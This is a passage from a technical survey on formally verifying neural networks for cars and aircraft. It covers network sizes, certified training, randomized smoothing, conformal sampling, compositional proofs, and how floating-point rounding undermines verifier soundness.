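The map's starting values are 15.4 million parameters that are fixed after training, so a verifier can treat them as constants. But once the network begins to fill in the map from the cameras, each of those values depends on the pictures, and the verifier has to bound it. The planner is about as large as networks that verifiers already handle, but a proof about it alone would face the same difficulty as one about openpilot's second network, because the planner's inputs are features rather than physical quantities.

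Some research networks for steering have far fewer parameters. *Autonomous Driving with a Deep Dual-Model Solution for Steering and Braking Control* (2024) reports 801,419 parameters for PilotNet, a convolutional steering network, and 303,180 for a slimmer version. The slimmer version uses depthwise separable convolution, which applies a filter to each channel separately and then mixes the channels. For a 3×3 filter with 64 channels in and 64 out, this cuts the number of weights from 36,864 to 4,672. It doesn't reduce the number of output neurons, so it helps verification much less than the parameter count suggests.

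### What the cameras add

The page for *tensorrt vad*, an open driving model, gives enough detail to work out an input dimension. The model uses six cameras, and it receives each picture at 640×384 pixels in three colours. That makes

640 × 384 × 3 = 737,280 values per camera, and
6 × 737,280 = 4,423,680 values for all six.

This is 29 times as many input values as VGG-16 takes, and 1,440 times as many as in each colour picture used by the braking system that Akinwande and colleagues partly verified. Rain, low sun or a change of viewpoint would affect most of these values in several pictures at once.

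Like AutoE2E, this model combines its cameras into a map seen from above. The map has 106×200 cells with 256 numbers each, or 5,427,200 numbers. If a verifier wrote each number as a linear function of all the input values, the matrix would have about 24 trillion entries and need 96 terabytes at four bytes each. Many of the entries could be zero, because a camera at the back contributes little to a cell in front of the car, but the matrix would need 16 terabytes even if every cell depended on just one camera. Computing the matrix in batches would save memory, as with VGG-16, but the verifier would still have to do the arithmetic.

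The number of neurons also rises with the number and resolution of the cameras, even when the number of parameters stays the same. A standard ResNet-50 has 191.5 ReLU neurons for each pixel of its input picture, which follows by arithmetic from its layer sizes. On one 640×384 picture it has about 47 million, and on six pictures

6 × 47 million ≈ 282 million.

That is more than 20 times as many neurons as VGG-16 has on its usual input picture, although this ResNet-50 has only about a sixth as many parameters. The same weights process all six pictures, so each added picture adds neurons but no parameters. The same image network can therefore be much harder to verify in a car with more cameras.

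openpilot's input is smaller but less certain. *openpilot 0.11* describes two camera views, one narrow and one wide, each with three channels of 128×256 values. Together they contain

2 × 3 × 128 × 256 = 196,608 values.

comma gives these dimensions for the network that compresses pictures for the simulator. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* gives the same ones for the driving network, but may simply have carried them over. It also describes an older driving network that took two consecutive frames from a camera, packed into 12 channels of 128×256 values. If the current network still receives its pictures in that form from both cameras, it has 786,432 input values, four times as many.

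The older format stores brightness at full resolution and colour at half resolution in each direction, so six channels of 128×256 values hold a picture of 256×512 pixels. The last two numbers of a camera network's input shape can therefore understate its resolution. One could confirm the resolution from the published model file.

openpilot's second network uses two seconds of image history at five frames per second, so ten sets of pictures can influence one steering command. Using the smaller estimate, the input is then 1,966,080 values. In the car, the first network processes each picture once and openpilot keeps the features, but a verifier that allowed all ten sets to vary would need ten copies of the first network, followed by the second one. Assuming that consecutive pictures resemble each other might avoid some of this, but would require a mathematical description of how a road scene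 can change in a fifth of a second.

### Small networks in aviation

Some neural networks developed for aircraft are small, including the ACAS Xu prototypes. Collins Aerospace, an American avionics company, has developed networks that estimate the remaining useful life of a mechanical component. An airline could use these estimates to replace parts when they are worn rather than after a fixed number of hours. The Collins networks in the VNN-COMP benchmark have 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, with convolutional and fully connected layers and ReLU neurons. They read 20 values at each of 20 or 40 time steps, for a total of 400 or 800 inputs.

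The benchmark checks three kinds of property. Robustness means that a small error in some readings changes the estimate by no more than a set amount. Monotonicity means that the estimate doesn't rise when an indicator of the component's condition gets worse. The third kind requires the estimate to fall in a given range whenever certain readings fall in given ranges.

Monotonicity expresses something engineers know about the machine. To check a simple version, one can take a recorded history with an estimated remaining life of, say, 200 hours, let the wear indicator worsen by up to a fixed amount, and prove that the new estimate never exceeds 200 hours. An equally simple rule for camera images is hard to think of. Darkening every pixel, for example, has no single correct effect on steering.

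Most verifiers decided every instance in 2025, but those results cover only selected histories and limited changes to them. They also don't show that the estimates are accurate, because a network that always answered "200 hours" would be perfectly robust and would never give a longer estimate for a more worn part.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace used a remaining-useful-life estimator as the worked example in their 2023 joint report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA). Learning assurance is EASA's term for evidence that a trained network, and the process that produced it, are fit for use in aviation. The report examines which parts of that evidence formal methods could supply. It is more relevant to practice than most academic case studies because a regulator was involved, but it doesn't certify a product.

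An aviation network can have relatively few parameters but many inputs. The network in the other Collins benchmark in VNN-COMP has 1.2 million inputs, about the number of values in a 640×640-pixel colour picture. It has possibly several times as many inputs as openpilot's driving networks, but fewer than a tenth as many parameters.

The remaining-useful-life networks are easier to verify partly because they are small. They also have simple layers, few inputs that vary, and inputs with known meanings. A maintenance estimate isn't part of a fast control loop, so a proof about a single pass can be useful. A network that steers from camera images would have none of these other advantages, even if engineers could shrink it to 262,000 parameters.

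### Sizes and evidence

In the table, "derived" means calculated from a maker's statement about another model. The input figures are for one moment, except those for the remaining-useful-life networks, which always take data from a window of time.

| Network | Parameters | Input | Status | Evidence for the parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li Auto, current on-vehicle model | more than 4 billion | not given | fielded | stated by the chief executive, reported by KrASIA |
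| openpilot, model for the add-on graphics card | 1 billion | not given | optional hardware on sale | stated by the maker |
| Li Auto, previous end-to-end model | about 400 million | not given | fielded | derived |
| openpilot, ordinary driving networks | about 33 million | 196,608 or 786,432 values | fielded | derived; published files allow a count |
| ACAS Xu, each network | 13,305 | 5 values | prototype | counted from the layer sizes |
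| Alpamayo 1.5 | 10 billion | four cameras by default, according to NVIDIA | offered for research and development | stated by the maker |
| AutoE2E | 79.9 million | six cameras | study | counted by its developers |
| Collins Aerospace, image network | 1.8 million | 1.2 million values | study | published competition network |
| PilotNet | 801,419 | not given | study | counted by researchers |
| Collins Aerospace, remaining useful life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 values | study | published competition networks |

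## Guarantees for larger networks, and what they give up

Researchers have published a guarantee for an image network with 66 million parameters, twice as many as openpilot's driving networks have, but it relies on random samples and is therefore weaker than a VNN-COMP proof. All the known ways of reaching larger networks change the problem. Researchers can retrain the network to make it easier to verify, or average its answers over random noise. They can also sample its outputs instead of computing bounds on all of them, verify one part at a time, or let only a few inputs vary. These changes may reduce the network's accuracy, the certainty of the guarantee or the range of inputs it covers.

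### Certified training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights until it classifies the training pictures correctly. In certified training, the program also computes bounds at every step, as a verifier would, on the network's outputs for all permitted changes to a picture. It then adjusts the weights to improve the worst case within those bounds.

Many methods use plain interval bounds because they take little compute to recalculate. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how these bounds give a lower limit on the correct class's lead over each of the other classes. If all the limits for a picture are positive, the network is robust for that picture. Training penalises limits that are negative or only just positive.

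The program can narrow the intervals by shrinking weights or by making neurons stable. A ReLU neuron whose input lies between −0.2 and 0.4 is unstable and passes on an interval from 0 to 0.4. If training shifts the input to between −0.7 and −0.1, the neuron is off for every permitted change to the picture and passes on exactly 0. The verifier then doesn't need to split on that neuron, but the neuron also contributes nothing to classifying that picture. Small weights and inactive neurons leave the network less able to tell similar pictures apart, so accuracy falls.

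Set-based training reduces this penalty by using tighter shapes than boxes. The CORA team trains with zonotopes, which record how neurons vary together, so training has less overestimation to remove. Developers can also combine the interval loss with the ordinary one. One of the vision transformers in VNN-COMP was trained with a weight of only 0.01 on the interval loss.

Ladner and colleagues publish figures for six networks. Konstantin Kaulen trained the networks for a 2026 benchmark and describes them as state of the art. Certified accuracy is the share of 10,000 test pictures that the network classified correctly and that α,β-CROWN proved robust within 1,000 seconds per picture.

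| Pictures and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

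Ordinary training reaches well over 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but at ε = 8/255 the certified networks misclassify more than 40% of the unaltered pictures. TinyImageNet is the hardest of the three data sets in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Certified accuracy on full ImageNet would presumably be lower still, because it has 1,000 classes and much larger pictures.

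CNN-7, the standard network in this field, has seven convolutional and fully connected layers. The layer sizes in its usual layout imply about 17 million parameters, nearly all in one fully connected layer, and about 230,000 ReLU neurons for a CIFAR-10 image. CNN-7 has more than twice as many parameters as the largest Metaroom network, and all 3,072 of its inputs vary. Certified training therefore extends full-strength proofs to larger networks.

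The wide network may be more robust than the ordinary CNN-7, but it is harder to verify. At ε = 2/255 its certified accuracy is almost six points lower, but α,β-CROWN also timed out on more than twice as many pictures. If all the pictures that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the ordinary one 72.6%. Across all six networks, the verifier timed out on 2,994 pictures, which would take about 830 hours at 1,000 seconds each.

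A proof for a network with certified training is as strong as any other, since it covers every permitted change to the picture. However, the developer has to accept the lower accuracy and be able to retrain the network. This trade-off can be worthwhile for small controllers, as it was for the robust navigation controller in ARCH-COMP.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing adds random Gaussian noise to a picture many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. It uses only the network's answers, not its internal calculations. The result is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, whose answer changes only gradually as the picture changes. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to a 2019 paper by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

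Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer for every picture within the radius

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose that σ = 0.5, and that the network answers "lorry" for 80% of noisy copies and "bus" for 10%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.8) = 0.84 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, so

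R = 0.25 × (0.84 + 1.28) = 0.53.

The formula works because the noisy copies of two similar pictures overlap. For any network, moving the picture by a distance r can lower a class's probability from p to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), and raise it to no more than Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ). In the example, a move of 0.53 could bring "lorry" down and "bus" up to about 41% each, and any shorter move leaves "lorry" ahead. The argument doesn't involve layers, neurons or bounds, so running the network forwards is enough, and the computation needed for a larger network grows only as fast as the computation needed to run it.

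R measures distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values, whereas most VNN-COMP properties limit the change to each value separately. A radius of 0.53 permits a change of about 135 brightness steps out of 255 if only one colour value changes, but only a third of a step per value if all 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture change equally. A radius that looks large may therefore guarantee less than ε = 1/255 does against a change that affects the whole picture.

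Nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly, so they must be estimated from samples. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tested a noise-trained ResNet-50 on 500 ImageNet pictures, using 100 noisy copies of each picture to start and 10,000 more for the estimates. A standard ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters and, at this picture size, 9.6 million ReLU neurons.

The risk level was 0.001, so each certificate had at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. At this risk level, even if all 10,000 copies get the same answer, one can conclude only that p_A is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to about 1.6 when σ = 0.5. Ten times as many samples would raise that limit only to 1.9. A simple correction for multiple classes divides the permitted risk among all 1,000 of them, which makes the estimates looser. The paper's improved method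 typically behaves as if there were only three to five classes, which gives larger radii for the same number of samples.

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a carmaker that deployed the ResNet-50 without the noise would have no guarantee. With the noise, the car has to run the network on many noisy copies of each picture. At 100 copies per picture and 20 pictures a second, that is 2,000 passes a second, and the most common answer among 100 copies may still differ from the smoothed classifier's true answer. The noise also hides much of the detail in each picture, since σ = 0.5 is half the full range on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

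### Sampling the outputs

Conformal methods also need only forward passes, but they give a guarantee about the original network. They draw random inputs from the permitted set, run the network on them, and build a region that contains nearly all the outputs. If the region satisfies the property, the tool reports it as proved with a stated probability.

For example, suppose somebody draws 8,000 random inputs and makes the region just large enough to leave out one of them. Could the region be missing more than 0.1% of all inputs? With a miss rate of 0.1%, 8,000 draws would contain eight misses on average, and the chance of at most one would be only 0.3%. One can therefore be 99.7% confident that the region covers at least 99.9% of inputs. (The shape of the region has to come from separate samples, since otherwise the test would be circular.)

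Hashemi and colleagues write the guarantee as one probability inside another. In slightly different notation, for a network f, a region R and a coverage c, it is

Pr[ Pr[ f(x) ∈ R ] ≥ c ] ≥ 1 − B(c; k, m + 1 − k).

The inner probability is over a random input x, and the outer one is over the random draw of the m samples. B is the cumulative beta distribution. The samples are ranked from best fit to worst, and the k-th sets the region's size. In the example, m is 8,000, k is 7,999 and c is 0.999, which makes the right-hand side 0.997.

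Hashemi and colleagues applied this to semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, car or pedestrian. A 720×960 street scene has 691,200 pixels, so certifying each one separately while keeping the overall risk to 0.1% would allow a risk of only about one in 700 million per pixel. The conformal method avoids this by treating the whole output as a single sample.

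Hashemi and colleagues use 4,000 of the sampled outputs as the corners of a region, because each output consists of millions of numbers and a simple box around the outputs would be too loose. They then measure how far 8,000 new outputs fall from the region and enlarge it accordingly. To keep the computation manageable, they first compress the outputs to the few directions in which they vary most. An earlier method trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large one and verified the small one with NNV, but NNV ran out of time or memory when many pixels could change.

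| Data | Network | Parameters | Input values | Samples | Coverage | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung X-rays | UNet | 14.8 million | 262,144 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 5.6 min |
| Eye scans (OCTA-500) | UNet | 5.5 million | 92,416 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 9.8 min |
| Street scenes (CamVid) | BiSeNet | 12.5 million | 2,073,600 | 8,000 | 99.9% | 18.3 min |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | HRNetV2 | 65.9 million | 6,291,456 | 921 | 99% | 3.5 min |

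The stated confidence is 99.7% for every row, but the formula gives 99.9% for the last one. HRNetV2 was the largest network, but its guarantee used the simple box and had a lower coverage. Its pictures contain more values than those from all six cameras of the open driving model *tensorrt vad* combined. On the CamVid pictures, the researchers also allowed every pixel to change, which no sound verifier has handled at close to that scale.

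NNV also includes a conformal method. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) tried it on three of the 72 properties of VNN-COMP's Yolo detector. With 9,230 samples per property, it reported all three as proved at 99.9% coverage and 99.9% confidence, in 111 to 132 seconds each. They note that the computed region may omit the outputs of some inputs. A longer calculation that uses such a region at any step also becomes probabilistic.

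The omitted inputs may be the dangerous ones. For example, a neuron might add half of its 3,072 inputs and subtract the rest, with each input varying independently and uniformly between −ε and ε. Its output can reach 3,072ε if every input takes its worst value. But random changes mostly cancel out, so the output has a standard deviation of only 32ε, and 99.9% of samples lie within about 105ε of zero. The true range is about 29 times as wide as the range covering 99.9% of samples. An attacker who knows the signs can choose inputs that reach the extreme, which random sampling would almost never find.

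This may explain NNV's 19 wrong proofs on CIFAR-100 in 2025, because a property can hold for more than 99.9% of random changes and still fail for one found by deliberate search.

The 0.1% in smoothing means something different from the 0.1% in conformal methods. In smoothing, it is the chance that the certificate is wrong, and a correct certificate covers every change within the radius. In conformal methods, it is the largest share of inputs that a correct guarantee can leave uncovered.

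### Proving a network in parts

Compositional verification still requires a proof that covers every input. It splits a network into consecutive parts and uses what the verifier proves about one part's outputs as the assumption about the next part's inputs. If the first part always produces values in some set, and the second part meets the property for every value in that set, the whole network meets the property. The verifier only has to hold one part in memory at a time.

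*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) presents CoVeNN, a tool that does this automatically, using either α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT for the proofs. The set in between is difficult to choose because the second proof fails if it is too large, and the first fails if it is too small.

Their worked example has two inputs, one between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1, and the first output has to be larger than the second. CoVeNN cuts the network where it has two neurons:

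1. A quick calculation proves that the neurons stay within ±5 and ±10, but the second half fails for a set that large.
2. Random samples stay within ±2 and ±4, which is probably too narrow to be true of every input.
3. CoVeNN tries ±3 and ±5, in between. The verifier can't prove this, but its calculation does establish ±4 and ±7.
4. The second half meets the property for ±4 and ±7, which completes the proof.

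The samples only suggest which set to try. The proof itself doesn't depend on them, so it covers every input.

Duong and colleagues tested CoVeNN on seven networks with 20 properties each. It proved 95 of the 140 properties, compared with 14 for NeuralSAT and 11 for α,β-CROWN when each ran alone. The standalone tools mostly failed because they ran out of time or ran out of memory on a 24-gigabyte GPU. The largest network had 110 layers, about 1.03 million neurons and 706,000 parameters. CoVeNN cut it into three parts and proved 13 of its 20 properties, while neither standalone tool proved any.

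That network has fewer parameters than the one in the TinyImageNet benchmark but is far deeper. CoVeNN proved the same 13 properties of it with or without adjusting the intermediate sets. On one of the image-reconstruction networks, the adjustment raised the number of properties proved from 3 to 20.

CoVeNN gives up completeness. It describes the values passed between two parts by a separate range for each neuron, which discards any relationship between those values, just as plain intervals do. The second part may then violate the property on combinations of values that the first part never produces. CoVeNN therefore returns only "proved" or "unknown" and can't show that a property is false. Cutting the network into more parts saves more memory but discards more information, so the method is unlikely to work as well with 30 parts as with three.

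The contracts used in closed-loop verification apply the same idea to a whole vehicle. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) separates the vehicle's controller and dynamics from its camera and perception network.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes software that supports such a division. A developer writes the network's specification once, in a language called Vehicle. The software translates the specification into a loss function for training the network, queries for a neural network verifier, and code for a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. One proof establishes that the network meets its specification, and a second establishes that the system is safe with any network that meets it.

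This can leave a very small network to verify if the specification concerns a controller, but verification remains hard if it concerns a perception network with millions of inputs.

### Letting fewer inputs vary

The largest network with sound proofs in VNN-COMP is VGG-16, with 138 million parameters, and most of those proofs probably let only a few pixels vary. Such a restriction can match a real event. For example, a sticker might change only a 10×10 patch of a 224×224 picture, which is 300 of its 150,528 colour values. But the patch can appear in 215×215 = 46,225 positions, and a proof for one position doesn't cover the others.

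A physical parameter can reduce the problem further. Suppose that every value in the picture x₀ gets brighter or darker by the same amount b:

x = x₀ + b, with −0.1 ≤ b ≤ 0.1.

The verifier can put this formula in front of the network as an extra layer, so that b is the only input. The matrix that links VGG-16's first layer to the input then shrinks from 483 billion entries to 3.2 million. If the limits are too loose, the verifier can divide the range of b into 100 pieces and check each one. Even in a network with millions of neurons, very few will switch on or off within such a small piece.

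The encoding has to keep b as a single input. If each pixel gets its own range, as in the Metaroom benchmark, neighbouring pixels can change in opposite directions, and the property may no longer hold.

Some changes have no simple formula, so researchers train a generator to produce them, as in the image-based control loops. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark that does this for shear, which slants a handwritten digit sideways. The generator takes one fixed digit and a few numbers describing the slant, and a classifier labels the resulting image. The published input dimension is 792, but 784 of those inputs are presumably the fixed digit's pixels, which would leave only eight that can vary.

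These proofs hold with certainty for every input in the restricted set, but that set is extremely narrow. A proof for uniform brightness changes doesn't cover a shadow that darkens half the road, and separate proofs for brightness and rotation don't cover a picture that is both darker and rotated. Each change added to a combined proof adds a parameter, which multiplies the number of pieces to check.

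### Whether a weaker guarantee is enough

The table gives the largest network of known size in these studies for each method.

| Method | Largest network | What the guarantee covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified training | CNN-7, about 17 million parameters | every permitted change to a picture | retraining and lower accuracy |
| Randomized smoothing | ResNet-50, about 25.6 million | every change within the radius, for the smoothed classifier, with 99.9% confidence | 10,100 passes per certificate, and noisy pictures |
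| Conformal sampling | HRNetV2, 65.9 million | at least 99% of random changes, with 99.7% confidence | 921 samples, and no protection against rare or deliberate changes |
| Compositional verification | 110-layer residual network, 706,000 | every permitted change | looser bounds, and no counterexamples |
| Restricted inputs | VGG-16, 138 million | every input in a much smaller set | no coverage of other changes |

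One argument for counting probabilistic results as closing part of the gap to deployed networks is that safety cases are already probabilistic. A safety case is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use, and it includes failure rates for brakes, sensors and computers. Demanding certainty from the neural network alone would be inconsistent. Tumlin and colleagues describe probabilistic verification as a middle ground between exact methods, which don't scale, and testing, which gives no guarantee.

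The other view is that a guarantee with exceptions is not formal verification, because formal verification is meant to cover the inputs that nobody tried. Conformal guarantees are close to ordinary testing with good statistics. By the same arithmetic, 1.5 million simulated aircraft encounters with at most one failure would support a failure rate below about five in a million for encounters drawn at random from that simulation.

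The probabilities are also far from those that safety engineers usually need. Aviation authorities generally expect catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Establishing even a miss rate of one in a billion inputs, at 99.7% confidence, would take about eight billion samples. At the average speed of the HRNetV2 runs, computing them would take 58 years for one picture. More hardware could shorten this, but a car's camera takes a new picture many times a second.

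A bigger problem is that these methods sample random changes to one chosen picture, while a failure rate in a safety case has to describe the conditions that the vehicle will meet. Sampling around a picture of a dry road doesn't cover a wet road, however many samples are drawn. Sound local proofs have the same weakness, so the objection that conformal guarantees don't cover every input also applies to a few hundred local proofs.

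The value of a conformal guarantee therefore depends on the hazard. Sensor noise is random, so if the samples follow the camera's actual noise, an engineer can combine the 99.9% coverage figure with other failure rates. The same figure is nearly useless against a sticker designed to fool the network. Protecting against that requires a method that covers every permitted change.

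## Whether a proof covers the network as it runs

Even a proof that covers every permitted change usually applies to an idealised network that calculates with real numbers. The network in a vehicle calculates with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and the hardware rounds the result of almost every operation. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations. The list includes every tool in VNN-COMP 2025 except two of the seven, PyRAT and SobolBox, and SobolBox isn't sound anyway.

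### The order of a sum

The usual 32-bit floating-point format keeps 24 binary digits of each number. It can represent 16,777,216 exactly, but not 16,777,217. The sum of 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 therefore depends on which two numbers the hardware adds first:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In the first line the hardware rounds 16,777,217 down to 16,777,216, and the 1 disappears. The true answer is 1.

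A neuron adds up dozens or thousands of products, and the ONNX file that describes a network doesn't necessarily fix the order of addition. *TAO* (2025) attributes differences between runs to the order in which hardware adds numbers, to software that merges several operations into one, and to the scheduling of parallel work. Developers can force a network to give identical results every time, but doing so slows it down and takes engineering effort.

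These differences are normally tiny, so they matter only when an output is very close to the limit that a property sets. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard looked for such cases by searching for pictures almost exactly ε away from the point where the network changes its answer. They found inputs that disproved the robustness claims of two verifiers.

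Rounding also explains why some counterexamples in VNN-COMP 2025 held on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues had not seen this in earlier years. PyRAT has no wrong answers in the strict version of the regular-track results and two in the tolerant version. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research on counterexamples that hold across different hardware.

Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, for which they translated networks from VNN-COMP 2022 into C code. Of 208 properties with known counterexamples, two had none that still worked on the C code (11 counterexamples in total). Those two properties may hold for the C code even though they are false for the original network.

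### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its limits always contain the output the network would produce in real arithmetic, even though the verifier itself has to round. It is practically sound if its limits contain every output the deployed network can produce.

The three-number sum shows how a verifier can have the first property without the second. Suppose the verifier uses intervals and always rounds outwards, so that its own rounding can't make them too narrow. If it cancels the two large numbers first, its interval contains only 1, the correct answer in real arithmetic. But a device that starts by adding the 1 to a large number outputs 0, which is outside that interval. If the verifier had added in the device's order, its interval would have been [0, 2], which contains both answers.

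Szász and colleagues built networks in which one part detects the precision or order of the arithmetic and switches the network's behaviour accordingly. Such a network can behave well in the verifier's calculations but badly on the target device. The networks misled every verifier the researchers tested.

They also argue that practical soundness requires much more computation. The number of possible orders of addition helps explain why. There are three ways to add three numbers, about 34 million ways to add ten, and about 2.7 × 10^78 ways to add the 50 products and one bias in a typical ACAS Xu neuron. A verifier can't try them all. It can instead use a general bound on the rounding error, but that bound is looser because it has to cover the worst order.

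How much does this matter for a network that nobody has sabotaged? Murray tested it on a certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which calculates with exact fractions and comes with a formal proof of its own correctness. Any false certificate must therefore come from rounding in the network. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast one class's lead over another can change as the picture changes, and certifies a picture if

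lead > L × ε.

(Here ε limits the overall distance between two pictures, as in randomized smoothing.)

Murray found false certificates on ordinary 32-bit networks trained on images of digits, clothing and colour photographs, but only when ε was between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At normal values of ε, such as 0.3 for digits, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none.

Murray then added a bias of one million to every neuron in the digit network's last hidden layer and changed the output layer to cancel the effect. In real arithmetic this changes almost nothing. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test pictures. But the rounding errors became about a million times larger, and 24 of the approved pictures had a counterexample within the permitted distance. A similar change to the photograph network produced 370 false certificates,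 7.9% of the total.

Rounding therefore looks like a small risk for a network trained in good faith and run at 32 bits, but it is a much larger one if the weights come from someone with a reason to cheat.

### Adding a margin for rounding

Murray's remedy is to require a larger lead:

lead > L × ε + E,

where E limits how much rounding can change the lead, at the original picture and at every permitted variation of it. To compute E, the certifier needs a limit on the error in each neuron's sum. For n products, the standard limit is roughly n × u times the combined size of the products, where u is the largest relative error in rounding one number. This holds for any order of addition.

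The first layer of the photograph network adds n = 3,072 products per neuron. At 32 bits, the unit roundoff u is 2⁻²⁴ and n × u is about 0.0002. At 16 bits, u is 2⁻¹¹ and n × u is 1.5, so the permitted error is larger than the sum of the products' absolute values.

The next table gives the percentage of test inputs that the method certified. For the last column, the certifier also ran the network at 64 bits to measure some quantities for which it otherwise has to assume the worst case.

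| Network | Real arithmetic | 32 bits | 32 bits, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

The character network lost only about one percentage point, while the photograph network, which has the same architecture, lost 27. Murray attributes the difference to the task, because the photographs' values are very large compared with the permitted change, which makes the rounding errors large compared with it too.

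For the physics task, widening the five hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons each also raised the loss, from 0.4 to 5.9 points. The widest network has 28 inputs and, going by its layer sizes, about 4.2 million weights. Certifying one input took 4 milliseconds on a laptop, after a one-off calculation of about three minutes.

The method certified nothing on any network at 16 bits, which is a serious limitation because many accelerator chips are optimised for 16-bit or even 8-bit formats. Some chips multiply 16-bit numbers but add the products at 32 bits, and Murray expects that modelling this would make certification possible for those chips.

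The Lipschitz method adds a single margin for rounding at the end. Rounding is harder to account for in bound propagation, which most of the strongest verifiers use. ERAN, an older verifier of this kind, adds a rounding term to each product, and these terms build up from layer to layer. On the clothing pictures, it verified 49.43% of the test set with rounding ignored and 0.02% in its 32-bit mode. On the photographs, the figures were 41.26% and 0.02%. α,β-CROWN might also verify far fewer images if it accounted for the network's rounding in the same way.

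PyRAT's developers say it maintains floating-point soundness. Murray classes PyRAT's method, rounded interval arithmetic, as a remedy for rounding in the verifier, which makes PyRAT theoretically sound. Its 13 proofs for VGG-16 therefore apply to the network as computed in real arithmetic, and don't establish what it will output on a particular chip.

### Verifying the code

A more direct approach is to translate the network into a C program and give it to a software verifier, a tool that looks for errors in ordinary programs. Software verifiers can follow every rounding step.

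Rounding can change how even one neuron behaves. The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), never falls as x rises if it is computed in real arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. A proof that relied on SoftSign never falling would be wrong for the code.

Manino and colleagues tested eight software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single functions to whole networks. They worked out most of the correct answers in advance, in some cases by trying every possible 32-bit input. Each tool had 900 seconds of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per program. The percentages below are averages over the eight tools.

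| Programs | Number | Solved correctly | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers, 2 to 10 values wide | 86 | 42% | 4% |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% |
| Small networks built for the benchmark (four kinds) | 380 | 5.9–9.8% | 0–4.4% |
| Control networks from VNN-COMP | 296 | 3% | 0% |
| Probability-density networks from VNN-COMP | 35 | 0% | 0% |

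The tools did worse on single functions than on whole layers, mainly because single functions more often call the C mathematical library, which many of the tools don't fully support. Supplying the library's code didn't help much, since it gave the tools more code to analyse.

The networks from VNN-COMP have 64 to 512 neurons, which Manino and colleagues consider the upper limit of what these tools can handle. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 control problems on these networks, and the other seven tools solved none. But CBMC is not very trustworthy, because across the whole benchmark it reported 121 errors that don't exist. Of its 371 correct answers on the benchmark, 305 were counterexamples rather than proofs.

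ESBMC solved 162 programs, 124 of them single functions or layers, and gave no wrong answers. The researchers all work on ESBMC, but they ran the published version unchanged. Among networks that encode logic problems, ESBMC succeeded only on those with five or eight variables, which have at most about 700 parameters. A later version solved 231 programs but got ten wrong, and the 2026 version solved 114 with no errors.

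A bigger machine would ease the memory and processor limits, but the software verifiers also failed on parts of a network small enough to write out in a few lines. Manino and colleagues suggest adding methods from neural network verifiers, such as linear bounds and branch and bound, to software verifiers.

### Networks that use whole numbers

Quantised networks avoid some of these problems. To quantise a network, developers divide each weight by a fixed step and round the result to a whole number. With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.734 becomes 73. Adding whole numbers is exact as long as the total fits in the available bits, so the order of addition doesn't change the result.

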